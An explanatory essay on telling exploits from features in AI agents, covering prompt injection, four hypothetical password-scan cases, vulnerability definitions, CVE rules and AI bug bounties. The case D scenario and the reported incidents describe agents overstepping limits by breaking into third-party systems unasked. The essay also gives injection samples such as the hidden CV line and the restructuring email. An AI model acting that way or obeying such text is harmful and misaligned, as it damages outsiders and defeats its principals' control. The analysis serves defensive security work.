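# Telling an exploit from a feature in AI agents built for general action

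## Why the same action can be a feature or an exploit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on the world. For example, it can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. The notice adds that such systems can run with little or no human oversight.

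Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, make payments and maintain computers. An intruder would want to do many of the same things, such as running commands, reading private files, sending messages in someone else's name and spending their money. This makes it hard to define a security flaw in an agent. Security engineers use the word "exploit" for an input or series of steps that makes a system break a security rule, and "vulnerability" for the condition in the system that makes the exploit possible. Both definitions depend on a rule, and for an agent that rule cannot be a list of forbidden actions, because the agent needs to take most of those actions to do its job.

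### Agents, tools and principals

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model reads its context, meaning all the text it has been given so far, and proposes an action. The proposal is a short structured message that names an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and fills in the details. Ordinary software carries out the operation, and the result is added to the context. The model then proposes the next step, without following a sequence written in advance.

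To use a tool, an agent usually needs a password, key or access token that gives it permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get permissions. A user can delegate some of their own, or an organisation can issue the agent an identity with its own credentials. Either way, the agent tends to get far more permissions than its task requires. For example, a user of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, may sign in with an older type of token that carries the broad "repo" permission. This gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach, even if the user only wanted one bug fixed in one of them. Granting excess permissions is an old habit in computing (one vendor's analysis found that cloud accounts used 1% of theirs), and it persists because the holders seldom use the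 extra ones. It is less safe to assume that an agent will seldom use them, because it chooses its steps as it goes.

An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it ought to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Claude should trust them in roughly that order. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (2025), ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own fixed rules at the top, then developers' instructions, then users'. Web pages, documents and tool results have no authority in this ranking unless someone higher up delegates it to them. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to treat an instruction inside an email as information about the email, not as a command.

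### How text that an agent reads becomes an instruction

Those are rules of conduct that developers try to train into a model, but nothing in the model's design enforces them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the difficulty to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it draws no inherent distinction between instructions and text it should only process. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line in the same stream of text, and it may act on either.

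In prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent was only supposed to process. It is the usual means of hijacking, in which a third party steers an agent against its principal. The crude form, a command hidden on a web page, has become less effective as models have improved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a subtler attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was a dull work email about a restructuring. The email contained a list of action items, then a statement that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and then a request to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked for research on the day's emails.

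An email like that contains little for a filter to catch. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that classifiers built to detect injections scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, against attacks that manipulate the context and avoid the familiar vocabulary. But some of the claims in such emails are true, so an agent that ignores every approval sent by email will also ignore the real ones.

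### A calculator, a web server and an agent

The question seldom arose in this form with older software. A pocket calculator only does arithmetic, so nearly every harmful thing a machine could do falls outside its purpose. If it gives a wrong sum, it is faulty no matter who pressed the keys.

A web server is more exposed, but its purpose is to serve pages, and knowing that is usually enough to tell an exploit from a feature. If a visitor's request makes the server reveal its password file or run a program of the visitor's choosing, an engineer can call that an exploit without knowing the visitor's name or motives. The engineer can often fix the flaw permanently, too. In SQL injection, long a common attack on websites, text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never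 interprets the text as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

A web server can host a fraudster's shop without a single fault, and nobody would call that a vulnerability in the server. So the distinction between a broken tool and a misused one is older than agents. But an agent's purpose leaves more behaviour open, because it is to do what its principals ask in ordinary language, including jobs that no designer foresaw. The most similar older tool is probably the command shell, the program an administrator uses to type commands to a computer. A shell will delete anything it has permission to delete, but it normally runs commands from the person at the keyboard. If that person asks to see a file, the shell displays the text without carrying out any instructions in it.

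*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as "a subject that writes its own program." In security, a subject is an active party whose requests a system must allow or refuse. Conventional access control assumes that these requests come from trusted code, but an agent's requests come from a statistical model working from a context that an adversary may have helped to write. The principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the rights its present job needs, is also hard to apply because an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen.

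### One set of commands, four cases

Suppose a company's agent has a shell, an email account and network access. The agent scans a range of network addresses, tries common passwords on each machine that responds, and logs in wherever one works to confirm that the password is weak. The table gives four ways this could have happened.

| Case | What set the agent going | Whose machines | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
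| A | The company's owner asked for a security audit | The company's own | Authorised use |
| B | The owner asked for the same check | A competitor's | Misuse |
| C | A supplier's document, which the agent was reading for another task, contained the instruction | The company's own | Hijacking |
| D | Nobody asked; the agent needed a file from a locked machine to finish another job | The company's own | Overreach |

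Misuse here means harmful use of an agent by someone entitled to give it instructions. Overreach means harmful or unsanctioned action that the agent takes on its own, with no attacker or malicious user involved.

In A, C and D the commands can be identical. In B the addresses differ, but an address does not show whether the machine's owner has consented. Someone with only the command log could not tell which cases were exploits. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states more generally that the same action may be legitimate or malicious depending on who commanded it and for what objective. In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) could construct an innocent reading for all 45 injected tasks they examined in two security benchmarks.

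The work in case A is an established trade. The NCSC runs a scheme under which approved companies test the defences of public bodies, and its *CHECK penetration testing* defines such a test as an attempt to breach a system with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" use. Unlike a real attacker, the tester has permission. In case A, the passwords need fixing rather than the agent, and a safeguard that stopped the agent would have prevented the company's audit.

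In case B the agent has again correctly understood its principal, the owner, and done as it was asked. Better defences against prompt injection would not help, because the instruction did come from the owner. The remedy has to target the owner instead. The model can refuse, the vendor can enforce its terms of use or close the account, and legal action is the last resort.

Closing the account in case C would punish the victim, so the repair belongs in the system. One possible fix is to lower a model's privileges to those of whichever party's information it is processing, a rule that David C credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a supplier's document would then have no more access to the company's shell than the supplier has. The supplier need not be a criminal, since a business may have its own reason for addressing a customer's agent and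 still have no authority over it. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, a practice that had been part of its anti-abuse measures, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

Case D closely resembles incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts that during a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, an OpenAI agent under test entered a third party's system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models assigned to break into a fictional company's machine. The prompts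 said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models got into the real systems of three organisations, mostly by basic means such as weak passwords, and one model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others. Unlike in case D, the testers had asked for a break-in, though not into these systems. Still, Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which suggests that an agent can overreach just by pursuing its assigned task with too few limits on the means.

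The remedies for case D are therefore a mix of a clearer statement of scope, narrower credentials, human confirmation before risky steps, and training that makes the model less likely to keep going.

### What hangs on the label

Anthropic's account of those incidents shows how much the choice of label affects the repair. In July the company judged them closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the test. Most of its proposed fixes concerned the test environment, such as checking the internet connections beforehand, watching the logs and telling the model which systems were in scope. By September Anthropic had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, altering the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that it was unauthorised.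 Another, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. The misconfiguration was still part of the explanation, but the company now also diagnosed recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed, and it added pre-release tests for the reckless and biased behaviour.

Institutions also use the labels to divide up work, but they divide it differently. NIST asked for evidence about prompt injection and, as a separate risk, about harm from models that no attacker has compromised. It asked respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it covers in other guidance. Its inquiry into agent security therefore includes cases C and D but not case B. OpenAI puts C and D under one heading, "misaligned goals", which covers both an assistant that follows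 malicious instructions hidden in a website and one that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. It puts case B under "harmful instructions". The heading matters a good deal to whoever receives the bug report, and a vendor that regards the behaviour as intended may decline to call it a flaw at all.

Liability is less settled. Operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms, which suggests that the company is responsible in case B. For case D, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) draws on agency law, the common law on people who act for others, which marks the point where a delegate oversteps their authorisation. On that approach, liability would depend largely on what the owner authorised when handing over the original job. Calling case C a "hijacking" does not settle how to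 divide the loss among the supplier that wrote the instruction, the vendor that built the agent that followed it, and the company that connected the agent to a shell.

A filter that blocks password guessing will block all four cases, including the audit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone patching the code or someone planning to attack it, and that restrictions have made good-faith work harder. The company's response is to give wider access to people whose identity and trustworthiness it has checked. That may well help with A and B, but it does little for C, where the verified account belongs to an honest owner and the instruction comes from somebody else.

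Below, we use the four cases to test four definitions of an exploit: departure from a specification, breach of a boundary the vendor has stated, action on the wrong authority, and use against a purpose. We then use them to test three ways of granting permission: by capability (what the agent can reach or do, whatever the reason), by intent (why someone requests the action), and by outcome (the results, whether predicted or judged afterwards).

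## Exploits as departures from what the software was meant to do

Most engineers would describe a bug as software doing something its makers did not intend. On this view, an exploit makes software depart from its intended behaviour in a way that breaks a security rule. Thomas Dullien expressed this idea mathematically in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). The paper concerns memory corruption, in which an attacker alters values in a running program's memory. Dullien thought that even in this area nobody had properly defined an exploit. His slides for an earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), list informal definitions then in use, including "Magic" and "I recognize an exploit when I see it."

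### The intended machine

Dullien describes the program the developer wanted as a finite-state machine, which is a set of possible states with rules that determine the next state and the output for each input. This "intended finite-state machine" has no bugs by definition. For nearly all real software, it exists only implicitly because nobody has written it out in full.

The developer starts with a general-purpose computer and programs it to imitate the intended machine. Dullien therefore treats software as an emulator, possibly a faulty one. He takes this approach because nobody can define a flaw without some idea of what the flawless version would have done.

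His example is a small server that stores secrets. A user sends it a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers, and the server stores the pair. Anyone who later sends the same password gets the secret back, and the server deletes the pair. It can hold 5,000 pairs.

Many malfunctions have no bearing on security, so Dullien adds "security properties" to the specification. These are statements about sequences of states, inputs and outputs, and they have to be true of the intended machine. "The server never reveals a secret" cannot be a security property, because the server is supposed to reveal secrets to people who have the password. What Dullien wants is for an attacker to have no better way in than guessing. He makes this exact with a game:

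1. The attacker writes a program that will send inputs to the server and read its replies.
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random.
3. The attacker's program exchanges messages with the server for as many steps as the attacker likes.
4. The defender stores the password and secret on the server.
5. The attacker's program carries on for a further number of steps.

The server has the security property if, whatever program the attacker writes,

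P(the server outputs the defender's secret) ≤ n / 2³²

where n is the total number of outputs that the attacker's program has sent to the server. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different 32-bit numbers. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries may therefore have a chance of at most 2.3 in 10 million.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

A real computer has far more states than the intended machine. Dullien maps states of the processor and its memory to the intended states they represent. Several processor states can represent the same intended state, since the server might hold the same pairs in a different order. The mapping is partial because many processor states represent no intended state.

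He calls a processor state "sane" if it represents an intended state, and "transitory" if the computer is partway between two intended states and will complete the move whatever input comes next. For example, the server is in a transitory state when it has stored a password but not yet the secret that goes with it. All other states are "weird". A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state.

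A program usually can't detect that it has entered a weird state, so it keeps applying its normal operations to memory that no longer holds what those operations assume. The attacker's inputs then drive a machine that nobody designed, which researchers call a "weird machine". Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, moving the computer from there into a weird state, and then programming the weird machine through further inputs until a security property breaks.

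A weird state does not always lead to an exploit. Dullien compares two versions of the password server and lets the attacker flip a single bit of memory in each. One version stores each password-secret pair with the memory address of the next. Flipping a bit in one of these addresses makes it point one cell too far, so the server reads a secret the attacker stored earlier as a password. When the attacker submits that secret as a password, the server deletes what it treats as the matching entry, which overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the defender's secret.

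The other version keeps the pairs in a plain list with no addresses. Flipping a bit can still produce a weird state, such as one with two entries under the same password. But Dullien proves that an attacker could get the same results without flipping anything, in at most 10,000 extra steps. That is very few compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords. Both versions run their own instructions in the proper order throughout, so an exploit does not need to introduce foreign code.

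### Does a general agent have an intended machine?

Dullien's definition works well for a password server. For an agent that takes on any job its user can describe, there is a short argument that it fails:

1. An exploit needs something outside the intended machine, either a state which that machine does not have or a breach of a property which it keeps.
2. The intended machine of a general agent is "do what is asked".
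3. Somebody could ask for almost anything, so almost nothing an agent does lies outside its intended machine.

If the argument is sound, hardly anything an agent does can count as the result of an exploit. Even the password scan that a supplier's document triggered in case C would not count.

Premise 1 is part of Dullien's definition, but its effect depends on which machine one examines. In case C, the computers running the language model never enter a weird state. They calculate each token as their programmers intended, so there is no exploit at that level.

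*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) nonetheless compares prompt injection to memory corruption, because a model's inputs are also its commands. Dullien similarly argues that sending input to any program is a way of programming it. This does no harm to the password server as long as every input leads to a sane state, so a memory-corruption attacker must first find a bug. Someone attacking a language model doesn't need to find one, because the model is supposed to act on instructions in text. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched".

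Bazinska and colleagues define an exploit without relying on a specification. In their definition, an attacker exploits a vulnerability in the model if inserting text into its context changes its output from what it would have been in normal operation. This covers case C. But a supplier who truthfully reports a late delivery also changes the agent's output, and should. The definition excludes the honest supplier only through the word "attacker", and it doesn't explain how to tell an attacker from an honest supplier.

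Departures can occur in the agent as a whole or in its parts. The parts often have narrow purposes, so Dullien's approach still works for them. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an add-on that generates images and secretly sends the user's login key to a remote server. This departs from what an image generator is for, and recognizing that doesn't require a theory of general agents. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, also departs from its purpose if it fails to enforce the limits its owner has set. So the argument applies only to what the agent chooses to do with parts that work as intended.

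### Is "do what is asked" a specification?

Premise 2 describes general agents fairly well. The developer of a phone app decides what it will do and which permissions it needs, and other people can check the code against that purpose. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that with an agent "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a task in ordinary language that can change along the way. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may already have read text from strangers.

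Still, the lack of a written specification can't be the whole problem, because ordinary programmers, as Dullien remarks, often have to work from specifications that are highly incomplete or do not exist. They can manage because people mostly agree on what should fill the gaps. It is obvious without a document that a password server should keep its secrets from strangers, and about as obvious that a company does not want its agent following instructions in a supplier's paperwork. "Do what is asked" is shorthand for doing what the agent's principals ask, within limits. On that reading, case C does lie outside the intended machine.

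This reading is harder to apply when an agent is supposed to pick up instructions as it works. To use a tool, for example, the agent has to follow the tool's manual, which is outside text. An agent summarising issue 745 may discover that the issue depends on another one, and reasonably summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such useful adjustments from prompt injection by where the new input came from and how much it changes the task. The acceptable amount of change depends on the task.

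Qu and colleagues try to supply the missing specification by comparing an agent to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code. An agent, they argue, should likewise preserve the user's intent, which requires four conditions:

- every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, or to outside content that the user has told the agent to follow;
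- sensitive data does not flow to unauthorised destinations;
- irrelevant text does not sway the agent's judgement;
- each tool does only what it declares.

None of the 11 defences they examined fully meets all four conditions, and they present the set as an ideal to measure systems against.

Case C violates the condition on instructions, unless the owner had told the agent to follow the supplier's document. But the attack on a competitor in case B can satisfy all four conditions, since the owner intended it. Case D falls outside the account because Qu and colleagues address departures that attacks cause, and nobody attacked the agent that broke into a locked machine to finish its job.

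The comparison with a compiler also assumes that instructions have a precise meaning. Source code has a meaning precise enough for a mathematical proof, but a request in English usually does not. This affects the condition on judgement, for example, where Qu and colleagues count text as irrelevant if it would not change the answer that "a correct reasoner would produce". Most people would agree that flattering remarks hidden in a research paper should not raise the score an agent gives it. But many tasks people give to agents have no agreed correct answer, and then it is unclear which influences the condition forbids.

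### Security rules without a full specification

Step 3 may not follow even if nobody can write out an agent's intended machine. Dullien's property for the password server rules out one result without mentioning the limit of 5,000 pairs or how the server lays them out in memory. A company could likewise state a few things that must never happen and leave the rest of its agent's job open. The table applies four possible rules to the four cases.

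| Rule for the agent | A: audit of the company's machines | B: attack on a competitor | C: scan set off by a supplier's document | D: break-in to finish a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never log in with a guessed password | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Log in only to machines on the company's list | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Never let outside text affect which machines it logs in to | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
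| Guess passwords only when a principal has asked for a password check | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks |

The ban on guessed passwords is not a security property of this agent in Dullien's sense, because an agent meant to carry out audits breaks it in ordinary service. But a company that adopted both the list of machines and the rule requiring a request would permit the audit and forbid the other three cases, without having to describe the agent's other purposes. The argument therefore fails in its strongest form, because a general agent can have security rules that some of its possible behaviour would break.

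However, the list of machines restrains the owner in case B only if the owner can't edit it. In Dullien's game the attacker and the defender are different people, but in case B the owner controls the agent, and the victim is a competitor outside the system. A rule that protects the competitor therefore has to come from someone the owner can't overrule, such as the agent's vendor.

Ordinary software can compare an address with a list, but the rule also requires a request, which someone or something has to interpret. If the owner says "get the backup server working again" and nobody remembers its password, it is debatable whether the owner has asked the agent to guess it. Who made the request matters too. That question is familiar from older work on the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them.

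The rules cover only password guessing. The agent can also read payroll files, delete logs and send email, and each of these would need its own rules. Christodorescu and colleagues needed a three-part policy for a single comment on GitLab, and the user's next request made that policy outdated.

If the model itself has to follow the rules, it will sometimes fail. That alone does not disqualify the rules, since Dullien's property allows for luck. But he sets a very low limit on the attacker's chance of success, and that limit holds against every program an attacker could write. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Against the password server, the same attacker would have about a 2 in 100 million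 chance.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

The table's rule against outside influence is too strict, because a supplier may have a good reason to tell the agent that a server has moved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) finds that noninterference, a classical requirement that nothing an outsider observes may depend on secret data, is too strict in a similar way. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times would violate this requirement even when working as intended.

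Dongol's solution is to compare the agent with an imaginary twin that carries out the same plan under the same safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if everything an attacker can learn from it could also have been learned from the twin. Nobody has to write a separate list of permitted disclosures, because whatever the twin would reveal in doing the task is permitted.

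Suppose a user, Alice, lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the command "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. Dongol counts this as secure, because a genuine request would have got the attacker the same calendar. An agent can therefore obey an injected command without a security breach in this sense. It would be a breach if the email also got the agent to include a private reset code, because no email would get that code from an agent working as intended. Dongol used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to reach verdicts on 25 small example agents.

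This is probably the best answer to the argument, but it requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, such as the company's agent in cases A to D, because without a plan there is no twin to compare them with. Dongol also considers only leaks, so an injected scan of the company's own machines would be out of scope unless the results reached an outsider.

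The company could make its agent commit to a plan before opening the supplier's document, such as "read the delivery dates and enter them in the spreadsheet". A password scan would then be an obvious departure from the plan. In effect, the company would be writing a small specification for each task. But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that must plan without seeing outside content does badly at tasks where the next step depends on what it finds.

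### How Microsoft reclassified document macros

Software companies dealt with abuse of working features long before AI agents existed. Zeltser, in *How Malicious Code Can Run in Microsoft Office Documents*, distinguishes attacks that exploit a vulnerability in Office from attacks that use functions Office provides, such as macros. A macro is a small program inside a document that can, for example, fill in a spreadsheet automatically. Microsoft (2012) describes protections against an attack that exploited a vulnerability, listed in the public catalogue as CVE-2012-0158. A macro virus needed no vulnerability, because Office was supposed to run macros.

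Criminals have used Office documents to spread malicious software since the 1990s, according to the security company Sophos. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that macros were used in 98% of the Office-targeted threats detected by one of the company's business services. By then Office disabled macros by default and showed a warning, but users could turn them on with a click. Attackers therefore put a message at the top of the document urging the reader to do so. In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators an optional setting that blocked macros in files from the internet.

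In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It began a preview in April, withdrew the change in July, and resumed the rollout later that month. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how the block works. Windows attaches a "Mark of the Web" to files that come from the internet. When someone opens a marked file containing macros, Office checks whether the file is in a trusted location, whether a trusted publisher has signed the macros, whether the organisation's policy already blocks or allows them, and whether the user had enabled the file's content before the change. If none of these applies, Office blocks the macros and no longer offers a button to enable them. A user who trusts the file can still remove the mark in its properties.

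Microsoft changed what Office was meant to do rather than repairing a bug in macros, and the same macro still runs from a trusted location. Before 2022, Office was working as designed when an emailed macro ran after one careless click. Under the new default, a trick that ran the macro with the mark still in place would depart from the design, and so would be a flaw to fix. Microsoft created this security property without specifying what macros may do. The property depends on where a file came from, and it has gaps. For example, files that OneDrive copies to a computer automatically do not carry the mark.

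A similar default for agents would stop text from outside the company from triggering shell commands unless someone had approved the source. That would deal with case C and still allow the owner's audit. It would not prevent case B, just as the macro block does not stop people from writing harmful macros and running them themselves. It would also interfere with ordinary work more than Microsoft's change did. Most people can read and edit documents without macros, according to Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*. An agent under the new default could still summarise a supplier's invoice, but it would need approval to follow the installation guide for a program the owner had asked it to set up.

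## What registries and vendors accept as a vulnerability

Whoever receives a bug report has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability, even if nobody has settled what the product was meant to do. Public registries and software companies have written rules for this, which determine whether a flaw gets a public ID number, an urgent repair or a payment to its finder. A flaw can get one of these without the others.

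### The CVE rules

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program maintains the public catalogue that lists the Office flaw CVE-2012-0158. It authorises other organisations to assign CVE numbers, many of which are companies that number flaws in their own products. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out what these organisations should count as a vulnerability. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

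Under these rules, a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy states what must never happen in a system, whoever is using it. Because the policy can be implicit, an authority can treat the scan in case C as a violation even if the company never wrote a rule against it.

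The definition is less helpful with cases B and D. In case B the agent violates the competitor's security policy, but the weakness it uses is the competitor's bad password, not a flaw in the agent. In case D the agent breaks what most owners would consider an implicit policy, but nobody exploits it. An authority might therefore reject case D under the first half of the definition and accept it under the second. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend assigning a number so that people can discuss the problem under a common name.

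Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, numbering authorities should agree. No rule gives the same weight to a supplier's denial. A supplier that numbers its own flaws gets the first chance to assign or refuse a number. But once a flaw is public, if the supplier refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a Root, must decide for itself. Before publication, a researcher who disagrees with the supplier must use a dispute procedure. No authority may refuse a number solely because the product uses AI.

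Rule 4.1.3 covers default settings, which matter a great deal for an agent that comes with a shell and an email account. Authorities should normally count an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if it allows direct exploitation or would surprise users, but they may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently documented. If an authorised user makes a well-documented change to the default, they should not count the result as a vulnerability. A vendor whose agent ran commands from any document it opened would have a weak case for calling this a feature if it was a default mentioned only deep in a manual. The case would be stronger if the owner had switched the behaviour on after a clear warning. According to the rules, decisions about defaults are more open to dispute than others.

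### Refusals and injection filters

Some defences, such as antivirus scanners, catch many attacks but can't catch all of them. Under rule 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector or mitigation should not normally count as a vulnerability. It can count if the defence's technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

The rule doesn't mention language models, but it seems to fit two common defences for agents: filters that scan incoming text for injected instructions, and the model's trained tendency to refuse. Both rely on statistical judgement and sometimes fail, so a researcher who finds wording that gets past either one has usually not found something that deserves a CVE number. This is sensible up to a point, because otherwise every rephrasing of an attack could get its own number, and few would have a lasting fix.

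But the rule exempts only the bypass. Suppose an injected email gets past the filter and the agent sends the payroll file to a stranger. Sending the file violates the company's security policy however the email got in, and an authority should ask what other defences were in place to prevent it. If there were none, the vendor was relying on an imperfect detector as its only barrier, and that design is a good candidate for the vulnerability. An authority that considered only the filter would excuse the agents with the fewest other defences.

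Under one of the rule's exceptions, the injection classifiers that did no better than chance against context-manipulating attacks are arguably "fundamentally ineffective" against them, though they may stop cruder ones. The rule sets no threshold for ineffectiveness. The other exception is easier to apply. For example, a programmer can fix a filter that checks the body of an email but skips the attachments by mistake.

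In case B, the model's refusal may be all that protects the competitor. The owner might get round it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model drop its safety rules. Under rule 4.1.6, that jailbreak probably should not get a CVE number. The harm to the competitor could still be serious, but the CVE catalogue is probably the wrong place to deal with it.

### Microsoft's security boundaries

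The CVE rules allow for an implicit policy. Microsoft works from an explicit list when it decides which Windows flaws to repair urgently. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows pose two questions about a reported vulnerability:

1. Does it violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature?
2. Is it severe enough?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a fix for a future version.

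A security boundary separates the code and data of parts of a system with different levels of trust. For example, an ordinary program must not be able to tamper with the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft lists ten boundaries for Windows, including those between users, between virtual machines, and between a website and the rest of the computer, and it treats nothing else as a boundary. It also states that no boundary exists between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because administrators can already turn off the protections.

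Microsoft ranks "defense-in-depth" features below the boundaries because they make attacks harder but aren't guaranteed to stop them. By default, it does not issue security updates for bypasses of these features. One of them is the Mark of the Web, which Office relies on to block macros. A trick that got a file onto a computer without the mark could therefore violate Microsoft's design and still not qualify for an urgent fix.

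User Account Control (UAC), introduced in Windows Vista, lets people do most of their work with limited rights and asks for consent before a program makes changes that require administrator rights. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft wrote that UAC was not a security boundary and that "potential avenues of attack, regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs", as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature*. Vista's designers had deliberately left some of these avenues open for compatibility and ease of use.

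A researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, explains that UAC's limited user and administrator were really the same account with different privileges, so they shared files and settings that an attacker could tamper with. In Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights automatically, which gave attackers more ways to bypass UAC. One public collection now lists 81 bypass techniques. Malware regularly uses known techniques, some of which still work on the latest version of Windows 11. The researcher had noticed another possible bypass years earlier but saw "no point reporting it", since UAC was not a security boundary.

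Microsoft later designed a replacement, Administrator Protection, which gives the administrator a separate account. A Microsoft employee posting as spoofy (2025), in *Evolving the Windows User Model*, described its main aim as a strong security boundary between the two levels. The Project Zero researcher found nine ways past it, including some long-standing UAC problems with public test cases, and Microsoft fixed all nine. The bypass that had not been worth reporting was one of them, although a change in the new design was also what made it practical. (Microsoft had switched the feature off by December 2025 because of a compatibility problem.)

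A stated boundary makes clear to researchers and customers what the vendor will repair, but the vendor chooses where the boundary goes. Vendors make the same choice for agents that ask a user to approve each risky command. Suppose a document containing injected instructions gets a command through without approval. This exposes a flaw if the vendor calls the approval step a boundary, but if the vendor calls it defence in depth, the fix may have to wait for the next version. Even the defence-in-depth label is of some use to customers, who learn from it not to rely on the approval prompt alone.

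### How vendors rate and reward reports about AI

Microsoft judges attacks on AI products mostly by their effect on people other than the attacker. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems that August. In a 2024 version of the table, a prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. It is "important" if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, is out of scope.

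Microsoft's bug bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but normally pays nothing for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Other programmes are more generous. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, rates prompt injection anywhere from low to high severity and lists system-prompt leaks as a separate category.

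OpenAI (2026) launched a separate "safety" bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". This lets the company pay for a report without first deciding whether the problem is a vulnerability. The programme covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The restructuring email from 2025, which worked half the time, would just meet that threshold. OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

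The 50% threshold probably keeps reviewers from spending time on attacks they can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an email hijacks one agent in ten, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 100 victims.

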